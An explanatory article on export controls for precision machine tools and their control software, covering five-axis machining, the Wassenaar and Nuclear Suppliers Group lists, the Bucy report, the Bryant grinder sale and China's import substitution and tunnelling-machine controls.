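# Export Controls on Precision Machine Tools and Their Control Software

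## What machine tools and their controllers do, and who restricts their export

Export controls on machine tools are national laws that require a company to get its government's permission before shipping certain metal-cutting machines abroad. They also cover the electronic controllers that steer the machines, and the software inside them. Governments restrict these goods because they are dual-use, meaning they have both civilian and military uses. A machine that cuts blades for a power-station turbine can also cut blades for a fighter engine. *War Machine* (2024), a study of Russian procurement published by the American research group C4ADS, describes defence industries worldwide using such machines to make everything from mortar shells to cruise missiles.

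A machine tool is a powered machine that shapes metal or another hard material, and the ones covered here do so by cutting material away. In turning, the workpiece spins against a cutting edge, which suits round parts such as shafts. In milling, the cutter spins and moves across the workpiece. In grinding, an abrasive wheel removes very thin layers, often as the last step on a hard or precise part. Some machines combine two or more of these. Advanced machines all run under numerical control (NC, or CNC when a computer does the work), which means that a controller, rather than a person turning a handwheel, moves the tool according to coded instructions.

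### From a computer model to a finished blade

A turbine blade illustrates the process well. *Milling with SINUMERIK* (2018), a manual from the German company Siemens for its controllers, includes a worked example.

The designer draws the blade in a computer-aided design (CAD) program as a smooth surface. A computer-aided manufacturing (CAM) program then plans the cutter's path. It typically replaces the surface with a mesh of small flat facets and lays tool paths over them. Smaller facets follow the design more closely but make the resulting program longer. For finishing cuts, Siemens recommends a tolerance of 0.002 mm, or 2 micrometres (µm). Once a simulation has shown that nothing will collide, software called a postprocessor translates the paths into the part program, which is code that the particular controller accepts.

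In the Siemens example, the cutter first roughs out the upper and lower faces of the blade in flat layers. A ball-shaped cutter 6 mm across then finishes the surface along a helical path. The finishing program gives each position as six numbers, three for the location of the tool tip and three for the direction the tool points. It has roughly 1,300 lines, numbered in fives up to 6610. Two successive positions near the start are about a third of a millimetre apart. At that spacing, the cutter's intended speed of 2,000 mm a minute requires about a hundred lines a second.

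The controller turns this list into motion, first calculating the position each axis must take. Suppose the tool should point along the diagonal of a cube, a direction the program gives as (1, 1, 1). On one common type of machine, this requires a tilt of arccos(1/√3), or 54.74°, and a turn of 45°. Tilting the tool also moves its tip out of place, so the controller must move the other axes to bring the tip back. A machine with differently arranged joints needs different angles for the same cut. The controller's software calculates these angles from a model of the machine's geometry, so the programmer does not have to.

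The controller then smooths the path, because a machine that followed a thousand short straight lines exactly would jerk at every corner and leave marks on the metal. It fits a curve through a run of lines, within a set tolerance, and reads ahead so that it can slow down in time for a tight bend. Much of what a buyer pays for in a high-end controller is software of this kind.

The controller then sends its commands to the motors. *Accuracy of Feed Axes* (2006), a technical paper from Heidenhain, a German maker of measuring devices and controllers, describes the usual arrangement. A servo motor turns a ball screw, a long threaded rod with a nut that rides on recirculating balls, and the nut pushes the slide that carries the tool or workpiece. An encoder, a position sensor, sends its readings to the controller, which compares them with the commanded position and drives the motor to correct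 any difference. The controller does this repeatedly for every axis at once.

A machine tool's accuracy depends heavily on where its encoder sits. An encoder on the motor measures only how far the motor has turned, and the controller calculates the slide's position from that. But the screw driving the slide heats up in use, and steel expands by roughly 11 µm per metre for each degree Celsius, which makes the calculated position wrong. When Heidenhain ran one axis of a 1998 machining centre back and forth at moderate speed, the position farthest from the screw's fixed end drifted by more than 110 µm within 40 minutes. The drift disappeared with a linear encoder mounted along the slide. Heidenhain sells linear encoders and so had an interest in the result, but the physics behind it is well established.

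### Why five axes

An axis is a direction in which the machine moves the tool or workpiece, or a line about which it turns either one. The three linear axes, X, Y and Z, can bring the tip of the tool to any point within reach. Rotary axes, labelled A, B and C, set the tool's angle relative to the workpiece. Two rotary axes are enough, because a third would only turn the cutter about the centre line on which it already spins. A five-axis machine, with three linear and two rotary axes, can in principle reach any point with the tool at any angle.

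In contouring control, the controller moves two or more axes at once and keeps varying their speeds relative to each other so that the tool traces a curve. For some jobs on a five-axis machine, the operator locks the two rotary axes at a fixed angle and cuts with the other three, which is called 3+2 machining. In simultaneous five-axis machining, all five axes move together during the cut.

Turbine and propeller blades curve in two directions at once, so the angle of the surface changes from point to point whichever way the cutter travels. A cutter held at one angle will therefore cut part of the surface badly. The tip of a ball-shaped cutter hardly moves as the tool spins, so it presses the metal instead of slicing it. Siemens milled the same shaft-shaped test piece at three fixed angles. With the tool upright, matt spots appeared on the narrow curves. Tilting the tool by 25° removed nearly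 all of them, and tilting it a further 10° about a second axis removed the rest, but the cutter tracks no longer ran parallel to the edges of the part.

Simultaneous five-axis cutting keeps the tool at a suitable angle across the whole surface. It also reaches into undercuts, allows shorter tools, and can finish deep or awkward shapes without re-clamping the part. But programming takes more work, collisions are more likely, cutting often takes longer, and the errors of the five axes can add up. Siemens advises customers to do as much of the roughing as possible with the rotary axes locked and to keep simultaneous motion for the finish. A workshop without a five-axis machine can still make some curved parts, but it should expect more set-ups, more handwork and visible seams, and it won't be able to make some shapes.

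Heidenhain points out in another paper that five-axis work also increases positioning errors in the linear axes, because they must make long extra movements to compensate for the tilting, and longer travel brings larger errors.

### Accuracy and repeatability

Two different measures describe how well an axis positions, and control lists use both. Accuracy is how far the axis may land from the commanded position. Repeatability is how closely it returns to the same point each time. Take two invented machines and send each of them to the 100 mm mark five times, always from the same side:

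| | Error at each landing (µm) | Largest error (µm) | Spread (µm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine A | +10, +11, +9, +10, +10 | 11 | 2 |
| Machine B | −4, +4, +1, −3, +2 | 4 | 8 |

Machine B is more accurate, but machine A may be the better purchase because it is more repeatable. A's error is nearly constant, so a technician can measure it with a laser instrument and enter a 10 µm correction in the controller, after which A lands within 1 µm of the target. B's errors scatter, so no fixed correction will help it. Most controllers can apply such corrections, according to Heidenhain, although the measuring is laborious and some errors change as the machine ages. Heat drift is harder to correct this way because it varies with the workload.

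An axis also stops in a slightly different place depending on the direction it approaches from, because of slack and shifting balls in the screw. Heidenhain puts the part of this error that comes from the balls at 1 to 10 µm. A test of unidirectional repeatability excludes the effect by always approaching from one side. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's list uses positioning accuracy and the Wassenaar Arrangement's list uses unidirectional positioning repeatability, both with limits of a few micrometres or less.

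### Who builds the machine and who builds the controller

Machine tool builders often buy their controllers from other companies. FANUC, a Japanese firm, is one of the largest suppliers. In its corporate profile, FANUC (2026) describes its controllers and servo motors as products "fitted to machines by machine tool builders", though it also builds some machines itself, including a compact machining centre. In its results for the half-year to September 2025, FANUC (2025) named the machine-tool industry as the primary market for its controllers and reported firm demand in China and India. Heidenhain sells milling controllers alongside its encoders. Fabricating & Metalworking (2014) reported that the German builder Hamuel, which specialises in machines for turbine blades, put a high-end Siemens controller on every model in one series and also used Siemens drives.

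The builder makes the heavy frame, the slides and the spindle, and adapts the controller to them. The Siemens blade program, for example, contains a few commands that the manual marks as specific to the machine's maker, such as those that release the clamps on the rotary axes. But a firm that can cast and assemble a good machine body does not need to write motion software, and few do. *Chinese Wrapping, Western Filling*, an investigation by the Ukrainian think tank StateWatch, reports that most countries rely on "only a handful" of major controller suppliers and that thousands of Chinese firms buy from Siemens and FANUC.

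One finished machine can therefore involve two exports and two governments. A Chinese builder imports a controller from Germany or Japan, installs it, and sells the result as a Chinese machine. The German or Japanese authorities may examine the controller's export closely but have no say over the export of the finished machine.

### The bodies that agree the lists

During the Cold War, Western states and Japan coordinated their restrictions through the Coordinating Committee, or CoCom, which aimed to keep strategic goods from the Soviet Union and its allies. Members could veto one another's exports. In the most notorious breach, Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway supplied propeller-milling machines and their controllers to the Soviet Union in the 1980s.

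After the Soviet Union collapsed, CoCom's 17 members agreed in November 1993 to dissolve it, and it ceased to exist on 31 March 1994. According to the Wassenaar Arrangement's own history, the states kept using the CoCom lists at national level until they agreed on a successor in December 1995 in the Dutch town of Wassenaar. The new lists took effect in November 1996.

The Wassenaar Arrangement covers conventional arms and dual-use goods, with machine tools in the category for material processing. Unlike CoCom, it has no designated adversary and has included Russia from the start. Its *About Us* page counts 42 participating states, including Russia and Ukraine. All decisions need consensus, so any one member can block a change to the lists. China and Taiwan, which both have large machine-tool industries, are not members.

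Countries also lost their veto over each other's exports. The Congressional Research Service's *Military Technology and Conventional Weapons Export Controls* calls the new principle "national discretion", meaning that each country decides what to export and no other country can overrule it. In the mid to late 1990s, according to American Machinist's *Wassenaar Failure*, the United States refused nearly half of all licence applications for machine tools going to Chinese users, while European governments approved almost all of theirs. The magazine is a trade paper sympathetic to American builders, and the two sets of applications may not have been alike, but a gap that large is hard to explain by the mix of machines alone.

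The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) has a narrower purpose. Its members agree export rules for nuclear goods and, separately, for dual-use goods that could serve a nuclear programme. The NSG's *Guidelines for Transfers of Nuclear-Related Dual-Use Equipment, Materials, Software, and Related Technology* (2023) list machines for turning, milling and grinding, along with software that lets an electronic device act as a machine tool's controller. Members should refuse a sale when there is an unacceptable risk that the goods will be used in a nuclear weapons programme or for nuclear terrorism. Many machines are on both the NSG and the Wassenaar lists.

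### Licences, re-export rules and catch-all rules

National authorities, not these two bodies, issue licences under national law. This is true even in the European Union, which has a common list. *Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2021) requires an exporter to get an authorisation for any listed dual-use item, but the member state decides each application. Sending listed software abroad electronically also counts as an export.

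An export licence is a government's permission for a particular export or class of exports. The strictest common form allows one exporter to supply one foreign user; broader forms cover several users or whole groups of low-risk countries. Before licensing the export of a machine tool on the NSG list, the authority should obtain a statement from the end user of what the machine is for and where it will be installed, and an assurance that it will not be used in a nuclear weapons programme. It should also consider whether the machine suits the stated purpose and whether the buyer has a record of clandestine purchasing.

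A re-export rule deals with what happens if the first buyer sells the machine on to a third country. Before approving a sale to a state that does not follow the NSG guidelines, the supplier's government should obtain an assurance that nobody will transfer the machine onward without its consent. Re-export is routine in trade, as C4ADS notes, but it is also a way to hide the real customer. (EU law uses the same word for something else, the departure of non-EU goods from EU territory.)

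A catch-all rule applies to unlisted goods because of who will use them or for what purpose. A lathe not quite precise enough to be listed can still make shell casings. Under the EU regulation, an exporter needs an authorisation for unlisted goods once the authorities have told it that the goods are or may be intended for weapons of mass destruction, or for certain military uses in a country under an arms embargo. Those military uses expressly include using equipment to produce military goods. An exporter that is aware of such a purpose must notify the authorities, who then decide whether to require an authorisation. Suspicion alone creates no duty under the common EU rule, but member states may legislate to add one.

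## Deciding whether a production tool is worth controlling

Every item that officials add to a control list costs some exporter sales and takes up the time of licensing staff. Governments therefore need a way to choose, and American officials and their critics have argued about the method since the 1970s. For a production tool, most of the argument comes down to four questions:

- Do weapons depend on the tool, so that a country without it would build fewer of them, or worse ones?
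- Do only a few states supply it, and will all of them refuse to sell?
- Could the target country copy the tool, or replace it with something else, within a few years?
- Is the military gain worth more than the trade that exporters lose?

A tool is a chokepoint if it meets three conditions: weapons depend on it, the target country cannot soon replace it, and its few suppliers could jointly refuse to sell it. Machines for making advanced chips are the best-known current example. If a country other than these suppliers' countries sells a comparable tool, the target can buy it there instead, a problem export officials call foreign availability. *Critical Technology Assessment of Five Axis Simultaneous Control Machine Tools* (Watts, Bolton and Miller, 2009), a study for the US Commerce Department, divides foreign availability into four checks: whether buyers can actually get the item, whether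 the source is outside the United States, whether the quantity is sufficient, and whether the quality is comparable.

Military dependence on a tool is usually the easiest condition to show, but on its own it does little to establish that the tool is worth controlling. Five-axis machines cut submarine propellers, compressor blades and gyroscope parts, but the licence applications that Watts and colleagues reviewed also covered machines for making cattle-insemination equipment and shoe-sole moulds. The wider a tool's civilian use, the more trade a country loses by refusing licences, and the harder it is to persuade other governments to refuse them too.

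### Why a tool can matter more than what it makes

An army uses up a shipment of turbine blades, but a machine that cuts them can keep working for decades. A mill that finishes two blades a day, 250 days a year, will make 10,000 in twenty years, and its owner can switch to another kind of blade by loading a different program. It can also cut parts for other machine tools.

A firm also learns much more about making blades from buying a mill than from buying finished blades, because it has to work out how to clamp the part, choose the cutter, write the program and find out why early blades failed inspection. Its engineers keep that experience after the machine wears out, and they can apply it to a machine of their own design.

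A task force under J. Fred Bucy, then executive vice-president of the electronics firm Texas Instruments, based an export policy on this point. Its members came from the Pentagon, the CIA, the Commerce Department and manufacturers such as McDonnell Douglas and General Electric. They studied airframes, jet engines, instruments and semiconductors, but not machine tools as an industry, so their conclusions apply to machine tools only by extension.

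The Defense Science Board's *An Analysis of Export Control of U.S. Technology* (1976), known as the Bucy report, concluded that the American lead over the Soviet Union lay in design and manufacturing know-how, or "the detail of how to do things". A government cannot take back what foreign engineers have learned, though it can stop the supply of spare parts for a machine. The task force therefore wanted tight control over three kinds of export: packages of design and manufacturing information, "keystone" equipment for making, inspecting or testing goods, and products that come with advanced instruction in how to use or maintain them. It thought most other product sales could go through quickly.

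The part of the argument most relevant to machine tools concerns keystone equipment, the Defense Science Board's term for a machine that completes a production line and lets the owner use all of it. Such a machine's importance depends on how unusual it is compared with everything else on the line. For example, a bearing factory might have ordinary lathes, furnaces and washing tanks, all easy to buy, and one type of grinder that few firms can build. Without the grinder, the rest of the factory cannot make a precision bearing. The task force thought that computer-controlled equipment often fitted this description, because it combines speed and precision with the flexibility to make new products later.

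A machine alone still transfers less know-how than direct teaching does. The task force ranked 17 ways of transferring technology, from complete, ready-to-run factories built by a foreign firm down to trade exhibits. Processing equipment came sixth when the seller supplied know-how with it and eleventh when it did not. Sales of finished products without operating and maintenance data came fourteenth. Members conceded that the order was arbitrary, though the four industry groups had largely agreed on it. They worried little about finished goods because they thought that taking a product apart rarely revealed how it had been made. They thought equipment alone would bring only incremental gains, but that it might offer a country that already had the surrounding skills "the only means of rapid product proliferation".

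The task force wanted to protect lead time, the number of years by which one country is ahead. It did not expect to keep any technology from the Soviet Union for ever. Suppose a Soviet plant can hold an error of 4 µm today and would reach 2 µm on its own in six years. If an exporter sells it a 2 µm machine now, the plant gains six years. If the sale comes five years from now, the plant gains only one. On this reasoning, a control should expire as the buyer catches up. The task force made an exception for "revolutionary" advances, those based on a break with existing practice, and wanted to withhold their key elements altogether.

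The task force also put almost no trust in promises about end use, because an end-use statement cannot stop the owner of a versatile machine from making military parts on it. It wanted officials to consider what the machine would enable its owner to do, whatever the application form said. This view is much harsher than the one behind present licensing practice, which still relies on end-use statements.

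### What the critics replied

The Bucy report's approach was supposed to shorten the list and speed up decisions, but within a few years both outcomes looked doubtful. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Technology and East-West Trade* (1979), written for the US Congress, describes how the Pentagon tried to turn the idea into a list of critical technologies. By January 1979 the Pentagon had named 15 broad fields, including software, telecommunications and advanced optics, and expert groups had made some progress in nine of them. Sceptics in government and business already feared that the new list would be as long as the old one, because officials would be reluctant to drop anything.

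If officials control the skills behind weapons as well as the items that go into them, nearly every advanced industry qualifies for control. The Pentagon's initial list of technologies to control, issued in October 1980, included videodisk recording and polymeric materials. In *Selling the Russians the Rope?*, a study for the RAND Corporation, Gustafson (1981) remarked that if this list had become official, the entire Commerce Department would have been too small to run the controls.

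The congressional analysts also doubted that any list could replace case-by-case judgment. Putting an item on an American list does not stop a foreign firm from selling it, and an item missing from the list may still matter a lot to a particular buyer. They suggested combining the two methods by quickly screening every application and studying in detail the few that raised a warning.

Gustafson's deeper objection was that the Pentagon treated technology like a disease that a country catches by exposure. After buying a machine, the buyer must make it work, spread its use beyond one or two showcase factories, and improve on it. In much of Soviet industry, managers had little reason to do any of this. Some Western experts estimated that each rouble spent on imported equipment required about five more for supporting facilities and training. By the time a factory had its imported line running,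 the line was often out of date. Gustafson concluded that the Soviet system's own obstacles held it back far more than any embargo could.

The Bucy group wrote that a transfer works only when the receiver has a clear goal, competent people and adequate suppliers, but believed that the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe had all three. So the two sides disagreed mainly about how well Soviet factories could learn. Gustafson accepted that they learned quickly in military and other high-priority fields, and supported controls there. The Office of Technology Assessment likewise cautioned against judging the Soviet military sector by the civilian one, because the military had first claim on the best people and equipment. The case for controlling a machine tool therefore depends heavily on which kind of factory will receive it, and a licensing officer may not be able to find that out.

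### The Bryant grinders

Both sides of this debate repeatedly cited the sale of 168 precision grinders to the Soviet Union by the Bryant Grinder Corporation of Vermont. The Commerce Department approved the export in August 1972, after much argument inside the government. The machines were for making miniature ball bearings, which have many civilian uses, for example in commercial aircraft, but also go into the gyroscopes that guide long-range missiles. Rough bearings make a gyroscope drift, which sends the missile off course.

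Less than a year after the approval, the Soviet Union began flight tests of missiles with multiple warheads that could each strike a separate target (MIRVs). According to Gustafson, who gives the most careful account of the case, critics charged that the Soviet Union could not have put the new missiles into production without the imported machines. These critics included Daniel Graham, a retired general who had headed the Defense Intelligence Agency. The story became widely known, and the conservative campaigner Phyllis Schlafly, who put the number of imported machines at 164, used it as an example of a country arming its enemy.

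The timing does not fit the accusation, because the Soviet Union would have had to receive the grinders, install them, make bearings, build gyroscopes and fit them to missiles in under a year. By 1981 the American intelligence agencies officially held that the machines had arrived too late to fill a crucial gap in that generation of missiles. The Soviet Union already owned similar grinders from non-American makers. The Bryant machines were not the best on the market, since some American firms were using Japanese ones from Seiko Seiki. Edwin Speaker of the Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in 1976 that Soviet missiles had flown with reasonably good gyroscopes before the sale.

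A weaker version of the charge, that better grinders could have given Soviet factories more usable bearings for the same work, is harder to dismiss. These factories finished their bearings largely by hand and threw away much of the output. Speaker also said that even American makers rejected about nine out of ten sets of the best bearings, and that supplying a single Soviet missile programme would take the full capacity of a fairly large national industry. Some American officials and commentators still maintained in 1979 that the Bryant machines were making a "distinctive contribution" to Soviet military production. Gustafson thought that foreign grinders in general probably brought a short-term gain, perhaps mostly to civilian customers who had been getting second-rate bearings. He did not rule out a military benefit, but thought the Bryant machines had come too late to provide it.

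Missile guidance depended on precision bearings, so the grinders were a reasonable candidate for control. The case was much weaker on supply. The Soviets had already bought foreign machines and could buy from Japan, so an American refusal alone would probably have achieved little. Washington could have sought a joint refusal with Japan, a fellow CoCom member, but that would not have removed the machines already in Soviet factories. A refusal would have cost the United States little, since the whole order came to about $12.6 million at $75,000 a machine, the price a Leningrad newspaper later gave.

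### What the Soviet Union built for itself

Gustafson retells the same Leningrad newspaper's account of a visit that Bryant's president made in the late 1960s to the Il'ich works in Leningrad, the main Soviet producer of such grinders. The factory had tried to build a high-precision machine in the late 1950s and failed. The president told his hosts that he could give them the drawings of every Bryant machine and they would gain nothing, because they lacked the equipment, materials and people to build it. The story is a strong illustration of the Bucy group's point about know-how.

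Moscow decided in 1971 to try again. By about 1974 the factory could show a visiting commission six machines: two Bryants, two of its own first models, and two exact copies of the American design. All six passed the test. The factory then made ten machines in 1975 and 1976, largely by hand. By 1977 it had produced 53, and after a second plant started making them, output reached 209 in 1978 and 234 in 1979. The total was about 500 machines, three times the number in the Bryant licence. Soviet engineers said the new grinders held tolerances of 0.2 µm, tighter than those of Western equipment, and had made further imports unnecessary.

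These claims come from Soviet newspapers and the engineers involved, so they should be treated with some caution. One engineer wrote of patents in several Western countries, while another mentioned only Soviet ones. The project was nominated for a State Prize but apparently did not win. Gustafson rests his argument on the condition that the accounts have some truth in them. Still, the production figures are specific, and the account covers failures and delays at length, as well as successes.

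If this account is roughly right, it has two implications for export policy. First, the Soviet Union could at first copy an imported machine only as a hand-built prototype. Production in quantity took several more years, extra money from a ministry, help from research institutes and pressure from the top of the Communist Party. A country can probably do this for a handful of machines but not for a whole industry. Second, fear of denial played some part in the decision, since the newspaper noted that Bryant might one day refuse to trade for political reasons. But the decision came at the height of détente, when American trade was about to expand, and Gustafson thinks rising demand for bearings and the mounting cost of imports mattered more than any event in the West.

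Soviet success with controllers is much harder to establish. The grinder case concerns mechanics, abrasives and vibration, not motion software. In the 1980s, Soviet buyers obtained Norwegian controllers along with their Japanese propeller mills, which they are unlikely to have done if a domestic controller had been good enough. Russia's wartime imports of controllers suggest that its own never caught up.

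### How far China has replaced foreign machines

China is the larger test because it is a prominent manufacturer with a huge home market and a government that has made high-end machine tools a priority. Watts and colleagues found in 2009 that China and Taiwan could already make five-axis milling machines with linear positioning accuracy comparable to that of American machines, but did not find the same for five-axis grinders. A category as broad as "five-axis machine tools" can thus include some products that a country can make and others that it cannot.

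Recent estimates of Chinese manufacturers' market share differ so widely that they clearly measure different things. The consultancy CIC's *China's CNC Machine Tool Industry Report* (2026) puts the domestic share of China's five-axis market at 59.5% in 2025, compared with more than 77% for other CNC machines. The trade magazine All About Industries puts the domestic share of "high-quality" CNC machines at only about 20%, and cites a Chinese state media prediction of 60% by 2030. *From Istanbul to Shanghai, buyers chase China's machine tool boom*, from the Chinese business site Jiemian, reports that European, Japanese and American firms still hold about 70% of the high end of the world market.

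| Estimate | What it covers | Chinese makers' share |
|---|---|---|
| CIC | Five-axis machines in China, 2025 | 59.5% |
| CIC | Other CNC machines in China, 2025 | over 77% |
| All About Industries | "High-quality" CNC machines in China | about 20% |
| Jiemian | High-end machines worldwide | no more than about 30% |

The number of axes is a poor guide to quality, which probably explains most of the disagreement. Machines that make furniture moulds and machines that make jet-engine parts can both have five axes. Jiemian says the remaining gap is in high-precision finishing, the work that matters most for weapons. *Assessing Made in China 2025* (2025), by the research firm Rhodium Group, similarly lists high-end machine tools among the sectors where China remains highly dependent on foreign companies.

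CIC also expects the domestic share of the five-axis market to pass 78% by 2030, but foreign suppliers could still sell more than they did in 2025. CIC values the market at 12.9 billion yuan in 2025 and forecasts 35.2 billion in 2030. If the shares are measured by revenue, foreign sales would rise from about 5.2 billion yuan to as much as 7.7 billion while the foreign share fell by almost half. A falling foreign share is therefore a bad measure of whether China still needs foreign machines.

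These figures do not show who made the controllers. Chinese firms do produce them, and Huazhong CNC of Wuhan is one of the best known, but there are no reliable figures for their share of the high-end market. A machine counted as Chinese in the table may also contain an imported controller. If so, China's progress in building machines overstates its independence, and the controller could remain a chokepoint after the machine no longer is.

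### Does denial delay a rival or build its industry?

Supporters of denial can point out that China has spent state money on developing high-end machine tools for many years, yet foreign firms still lead in the most precise work. China has also replaced foreign suppliers more slowly in five-axis machines, which face export controls, than in simpler ones. The Bucy group hoped only to gain time, and replacing a supplier takes time even when it succeeds.

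Governments control certain machine tools because those tools are hard to build. China would probably have been slower to replace five-axis machines than simple lathes even if no country had restricted either. The market figures therefore cannot separate the effect of export controls from the effect of technical difficulty.

Refusing to sell can instead give a rival country's own toolmakers the customers they need. All About Industries reports that pressure from Washington and Brussels has greatly accelerated China's drive to replace imports with domestic products. Once a domestic machine is roughly comparable to a foreign one, Chinese manufacturers come under increasing pressure to buy it, and it is often cheaper. Revenue from those sales then pays for further improvements. Chinese machine-tool exports reached $23.18 billion in 2025, according to Jiemian. Metal-cutting machines accounted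 for $6.25 billion of that, up 11.5% on the year. Some of the Chinese makers now competing abroad grew by serving customers that foreign suppliers might otherwise have kept.

This argument has some merit, but it too is hard to prove. China's leaders wanted a domestic industry for economic reasons and would have supported one anyway, just as Soviet planners did. Western governments also never consistently denied China these machines. European authorities approved almost all applications in the 1990s. Watts and colleagues counted 217 applications to the United States for five-axis mills and grinders from 2001 to 2007, covering all destinations. The United States approved 184, refused three and returned the other 30 without a decision. China's rise shows what a determined country can do under loose controls, so it is weak evidence about strict ones.

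Selling machine tools to a rival can work in the supplier's favour. Gustafson argued that imported technology would prolong Soviet dependence if factories did not learn to build on it, because the equipment was already out of date by the time it was running. A partial control may be the worst choice, because the buyer learns that supply is unreliable but can still get enough machines to use and study while it catches up. If every serious supplier refused to sell, catching up would be slower and more expensive, but suppliers rarely agree for long.

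### What exporters lose

When a foreign supplier is willing to sell a controlled product, the exporter loses the business and the target still gets the goods. The American company Caterpillar's share of the Soviet market fell from 85% in 1978 to about 15% in 1984, Multinational Monitor (1987) reported, and its Japanese competitor Komatsu picked up most of the difference while Caterpillar waited for licences. Caterpillar makes construction machinery, not machine tools, and the restrictions were a political sanction over a gas pipeline, but the mechanism is the same for machine tools.

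Export controls can also drive away customers who face no embargo. In January 1987, the Los Angeles Times article *High-Tech Sale Curbs Found to Sap Jobs, Funds* reported that a National Academies panel studying American controls in the mid-1980s had found companies looking for other sources of items that the United States controlled. Cost and delay were part of the reason, but the panel gave more weight to a growing belief that American suppliers were unreliable. In its study, *Balancing the National Interest*, the panel concluded that policy should protect the economic vitality of allied countries and the technological base at home, as well as hinder Soviet purchasing.

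According to the same newspaper account, the Defense Department estimated that access to the controlled technology would save the Soviet military between $500 million and $1 billion a year, and that the United States would have to spend an extra $7.3 billion to $14.6 billion on defence in response. If those figures are sound, controls could cost exporters several billion dollars and still be worth having. The estimate is open to doubt, though, because it came from the department that most wanted the controls. The American figure is also exactly 14.6 times the Soviet one at both ends of the range, which suggests that analysts applied a fixed multiplier instead of estimating the response separately.

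The American machine-tool industry had mostly lost its leading position by the 2000s, and its trade association blamed export controls for part of the loss. Paul Freedenberg, the association's chief lobbyist, argued that five-axis machining was nearly 40 years old and that no one could keep it from an economy the size of China's, especially when allied governments saw China as a large market and Washington saw it as a threat. He said the Pentagon's resistance came from the Bucy report. *We told you so*, published in American Machinist after the 2009 assessment, presented the association's argument that a country with 6% of world machine-tool output could no longer influence what China obtained.

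Watts and colleagues partly support this. American licences took longer than those of other Wassenaar members, especially for exports to China, and American builders were losing ground to European and Asian competitors, particularly South Korean ones. Yet in seven years only two applicants withdrew their applications because the delay had cost them the sale. That number must understate the lost sales, since it leaves out customers who never asked an American firm for a quotation. But imports were also outpacing domestic makers' sales inside the United States, where no export licence was needed, so American builders had problems that faster licensing would not have solved.

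The 6% figure matters for policy whatever caused it. When the United States made many of the best machines, its own refusal to sell them had a large effect. As its share fell, effective controls came to depend on Germany, Japan and a few others. When the United States asks these allies to refuse a sale, it is now asking their firms to bear most of the cost.

### China's controls on tunnelling machines

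China has begun to apply the same reasoning to machines in which it is strong. On 19 October 2026 its commerce ministry announced export controls on tunnel boring machines, starting on 18 November. According to China Daily's *Export curbs imposed on tunneling machines* (2026), the controls cover the machines, their key components and related technology. They also cover walking excavators for difficult terrain and machines that spray wet concrete on construction sites above 3,000 metres. Exports to "sensitive" countries and regions in dispute with China need government approval. Other exports may go ahead after registration, with restrictions on passing the goods on.

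The ministry justified the controls in terms that Western licensing officers would recognize. Xinhua's *China imposes export controls on tunnel boring machines, adjusts dredger-related measures* (2026) quotes its spokesperson as calling the items clearly dual-use and saying that the measures followed international practice. A boring machine can dig military tunnels as well as metro lines, and like a machine tool it stays productive long after the sale. China's controls also extend beyond finished machines to components and technology, as the Bucy group advised.

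Whether tunnel-boring machines are a chokepoint depends on what buyers can do instead. India, which disputes a mountainous border with China, is an obvious buyer to watch. Its commerce minister, Piyush Goyal, said on 3 November that India would develop its own machines if China restricted supply, according to the Free Press Journal's *India Will Develop Its Own Tunnel-Boring Machines If China Halts Supply* (2026). EconoTimes' *India’s TBM Development Collaboration Predates China’s Export Controls* (2026) reports that India's plans are older than the controls. As with the Leningrad grinders, the effort to replace the foreign machine began before anyone cut off the supply. The EconoTimes article also notes that the Chinese notice does not state which category India falls into.

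## Drawing the line by axis count and accuracy

Governments that agree to control a kind of machine tool have to describe it so that an exporter, a licensing officer and a court would all agree on whether a particular machine is covered. The lists use properties that engineers can count or measure and that tend to go with weapons work. For machine tools, these are mainly the number of axes, which limits the shapes a machine can cut, and the precision of its positioning, which limits how closely a part will match its drawing. A test such as "able to make parts for a nuclear weapon" would also cover mediocre machines, because a patient machinist can make some of those parts on one.

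### The nuclear suppliers' limits

Item 1.B.2 of the Nuclear Suppliers Group list covers machine tools that cut metals, ceramics or composites and can move at least two axes under contouring control. It includes machines that leave the factory without a controller, as long as the maker's specifications allow for one. It applies to both new and second-hand machines. A machine is on the list if it meets any one of the limits for its type.

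| Type of machine | Positioning accuracy on any linear axis | Axis count |
|---|---|---|
| Turning, for diameters above 35 mm | better than 6 µm | no separate limit |
| Milling | better than 6 µm | two contouring rotary axes, or five axes at once |
| Grinding | better than 4 µm | two contouring rotary axes, or five axes at once |
| Spark erosion (except wire machines) | no limit | two contouring rotary axes |

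The list gives no reasons for these numbers, but some are easy to reconstruct. A lathe can cut a hemisphere with only two linear axes, because the tool follows a quarter-circle while the workpiece spins. Hollow half-spheres form the core of some nuclear weapons, and the same list has a separate entry for instruments that inspect such "hemishells". Since a simple lathe can make this shape, the number of axes would reveal little about the danger, and accuracy is a more useful measure. Grinders probably have a tighter limit because they are more precise as a class, so a 6 µm limit would cover many ordinary ones.

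For milling, a five-axis machine with a positioning error of 20 µm is on the list, and so is a three-axis machine with an error of 5 µm. The accuracy limit applies to "any" linear axis, so the most accurate axis determines whether a machine meets it. A mill that positions to 12 µm along X and Y but to 5.8 µm along a short Z axis needs a licence.

Only axes that move the tool and workpiece relative to each other during the cut count towards the five-axis threshold, so the axis that reshapes a grinder's wheel does not count. A second slide parallel to the first does not count either. A rotary axis counts even if it cannot turn a full circle. A lathe that can also mill is unlisted only if it falls outside both the turning and the milling limits.

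### What the exclusions show

The list's focus on nuclear bombs and enrichment plants is clearest in its exclusion of large, less accurate milling machines. A mill is off the list, even if it has five axes, when its X axis travels more than 2 m and has a positioning accuracy worse than 30 µm. Nuclear components are mostly smaller and need closer tolerances. The tools for forming centrifuge rotors on the same list, for example, are for tubes with an inside diameter of 75 to 650 mm. (A centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas inside such a tube.) But a navy or air force might badly want an excluded mill, which could rough out a ship's propeller or a long aircraft part. A government that relied on this list alone would therefore leave some machines for conventional weapons uncontrolled.

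Other exclusions exempt much of the trade in machines for small parts. They cover bar-fed lathes that take stock up to 42 mm thick and cannot hold a workpiece in a chuck. They also cover cylindrical grinders that take only workpieces of up to 150 mm and have no axes beyond X, Z and C.

The list also exempts special-purpose machines "limited to" making gears, crankshafts or camshafts, cutting tools, or extruder screws. The exemption depends on what the machine can do, not on the buyer's stated use, so a general-purpose grinder does not qualify even if a gear factory is buying it. This is close to what the Bucy task force wanted, since it distrusted end-use statements.

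### Testing a machine and declaring a model

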